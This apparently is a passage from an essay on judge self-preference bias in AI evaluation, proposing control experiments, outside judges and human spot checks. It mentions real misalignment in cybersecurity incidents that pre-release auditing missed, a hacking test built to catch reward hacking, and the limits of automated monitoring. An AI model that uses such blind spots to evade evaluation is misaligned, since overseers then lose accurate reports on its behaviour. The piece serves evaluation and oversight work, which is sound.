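The human verdicts have weaknesses too. The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. They released the reviews so that others could check them, and they repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. Two papers are too few to show how often AI research would pass such a review, but the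 reviewers' preferences alone are unlikely to explain the low scores.

### What a system card could report

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, which describes its tests and known risks. If a developer uses its own models as graders, the system card is a good place to report whether they favour their own family. To measure this, the developer could collect conversations with known faults, half from its own models and half from others, matched for how serious and obvious the faults are. Graders from several families would then score every conversation without being told which model produced it. The developer should report how often each grader misses faults in each half, because a single average could hide favouritism.

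A good result would describe the bonus only at the time of release. The bonus could change when someone later trains a model on the grader's output, so the developer would have to repeat the measurement for each new training method.

Replacing the judge also wouldn't show that the tests cover the right behaviour. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests, including a hacking exercise that is misconfigured so that no permitted solution exists. If the earlier tests never put a model in that position, a different judge wouldn't have revealed the problem.

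### A test that could catch both kinds of error

To test the honesty method from the opening example, the developer should train three copies of the small model. The first gets no treatment, the second gets the proposed method, and the third trains on the same number of the proposer's answers as the second, but to unrelated questions. If the own-family judge scores the third copy higher on honesty than the first, while programs and people find no improvement, the increase probably comes from the judge's bias toward its own family.

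At least two outside judges should score the answers along with the own-family judge. None should come from a family that wrote the training data or helped select the method. They should score one answer at a time on specific criteria, since judges showed more self-preference when comparing answers side by side. To avoid picking the most lenient judges, the developer should choose them before seeing any results and check them on answers people have already graded.

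The judges can't replace checks against known answers. Programs can test honesty by checking whether the model keeps to a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one. They can also test mathematics, instruction-following and whether the model still answers harmless requests. The developer should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable and use enough questions to detect it. A reasonable chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65% requires about 1,400 answers from each model, but the Claude study's instruction test had only 200 prompts.

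People should then grade a sample of answers from the treated and untreated copies without knowing which copy wrote each one. About 360 answers from each would usually be enough to detect a fall from 70% to 60%. At least part of this sample must be random. At Anthropic, according to Mint, an automated system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of the most serious. This is a sensible way to find the worst flagged cases, but it can't show what the system missed.

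Finally, the developer should measure the own-family judge's bonus before and after training:

change in bonus = (own-family judge's gain) − (average gain from outside judges)

A developer can measure the difference between the own-family judge's gain and the outside judges' gain. Subtracting that difference from the own-family judge's gain gives the outside judges' gain, so the correction adds no information about the method. But the developer can use the difference to decide whether the own-family judge is reliable enough to screen the next hundred methods without paying for outside judges each time.

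The combined results would help to identify the likely problem:

| Own-family judge | Outside judges | Known answers and people | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Gain | Gain | The method works |
| Gain | No change | No change | The relatedness bonus rose |
| Gain | Gain | No change or loss | The judges share a preference or a mistake |
| No change | No change | Loss | The method caused a fault that the judges miss |
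| No change | Gain | Gain | The relatedness bonus fell and hid a real gain |

Chen and colleagues could do part of this by having judges from two other families rescore the conversations from their Petri audits. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 also chose how to provoke the models, and new judges can only score the behaviour it brought out. A fuller test would also have a model from another family run some of the conversations.
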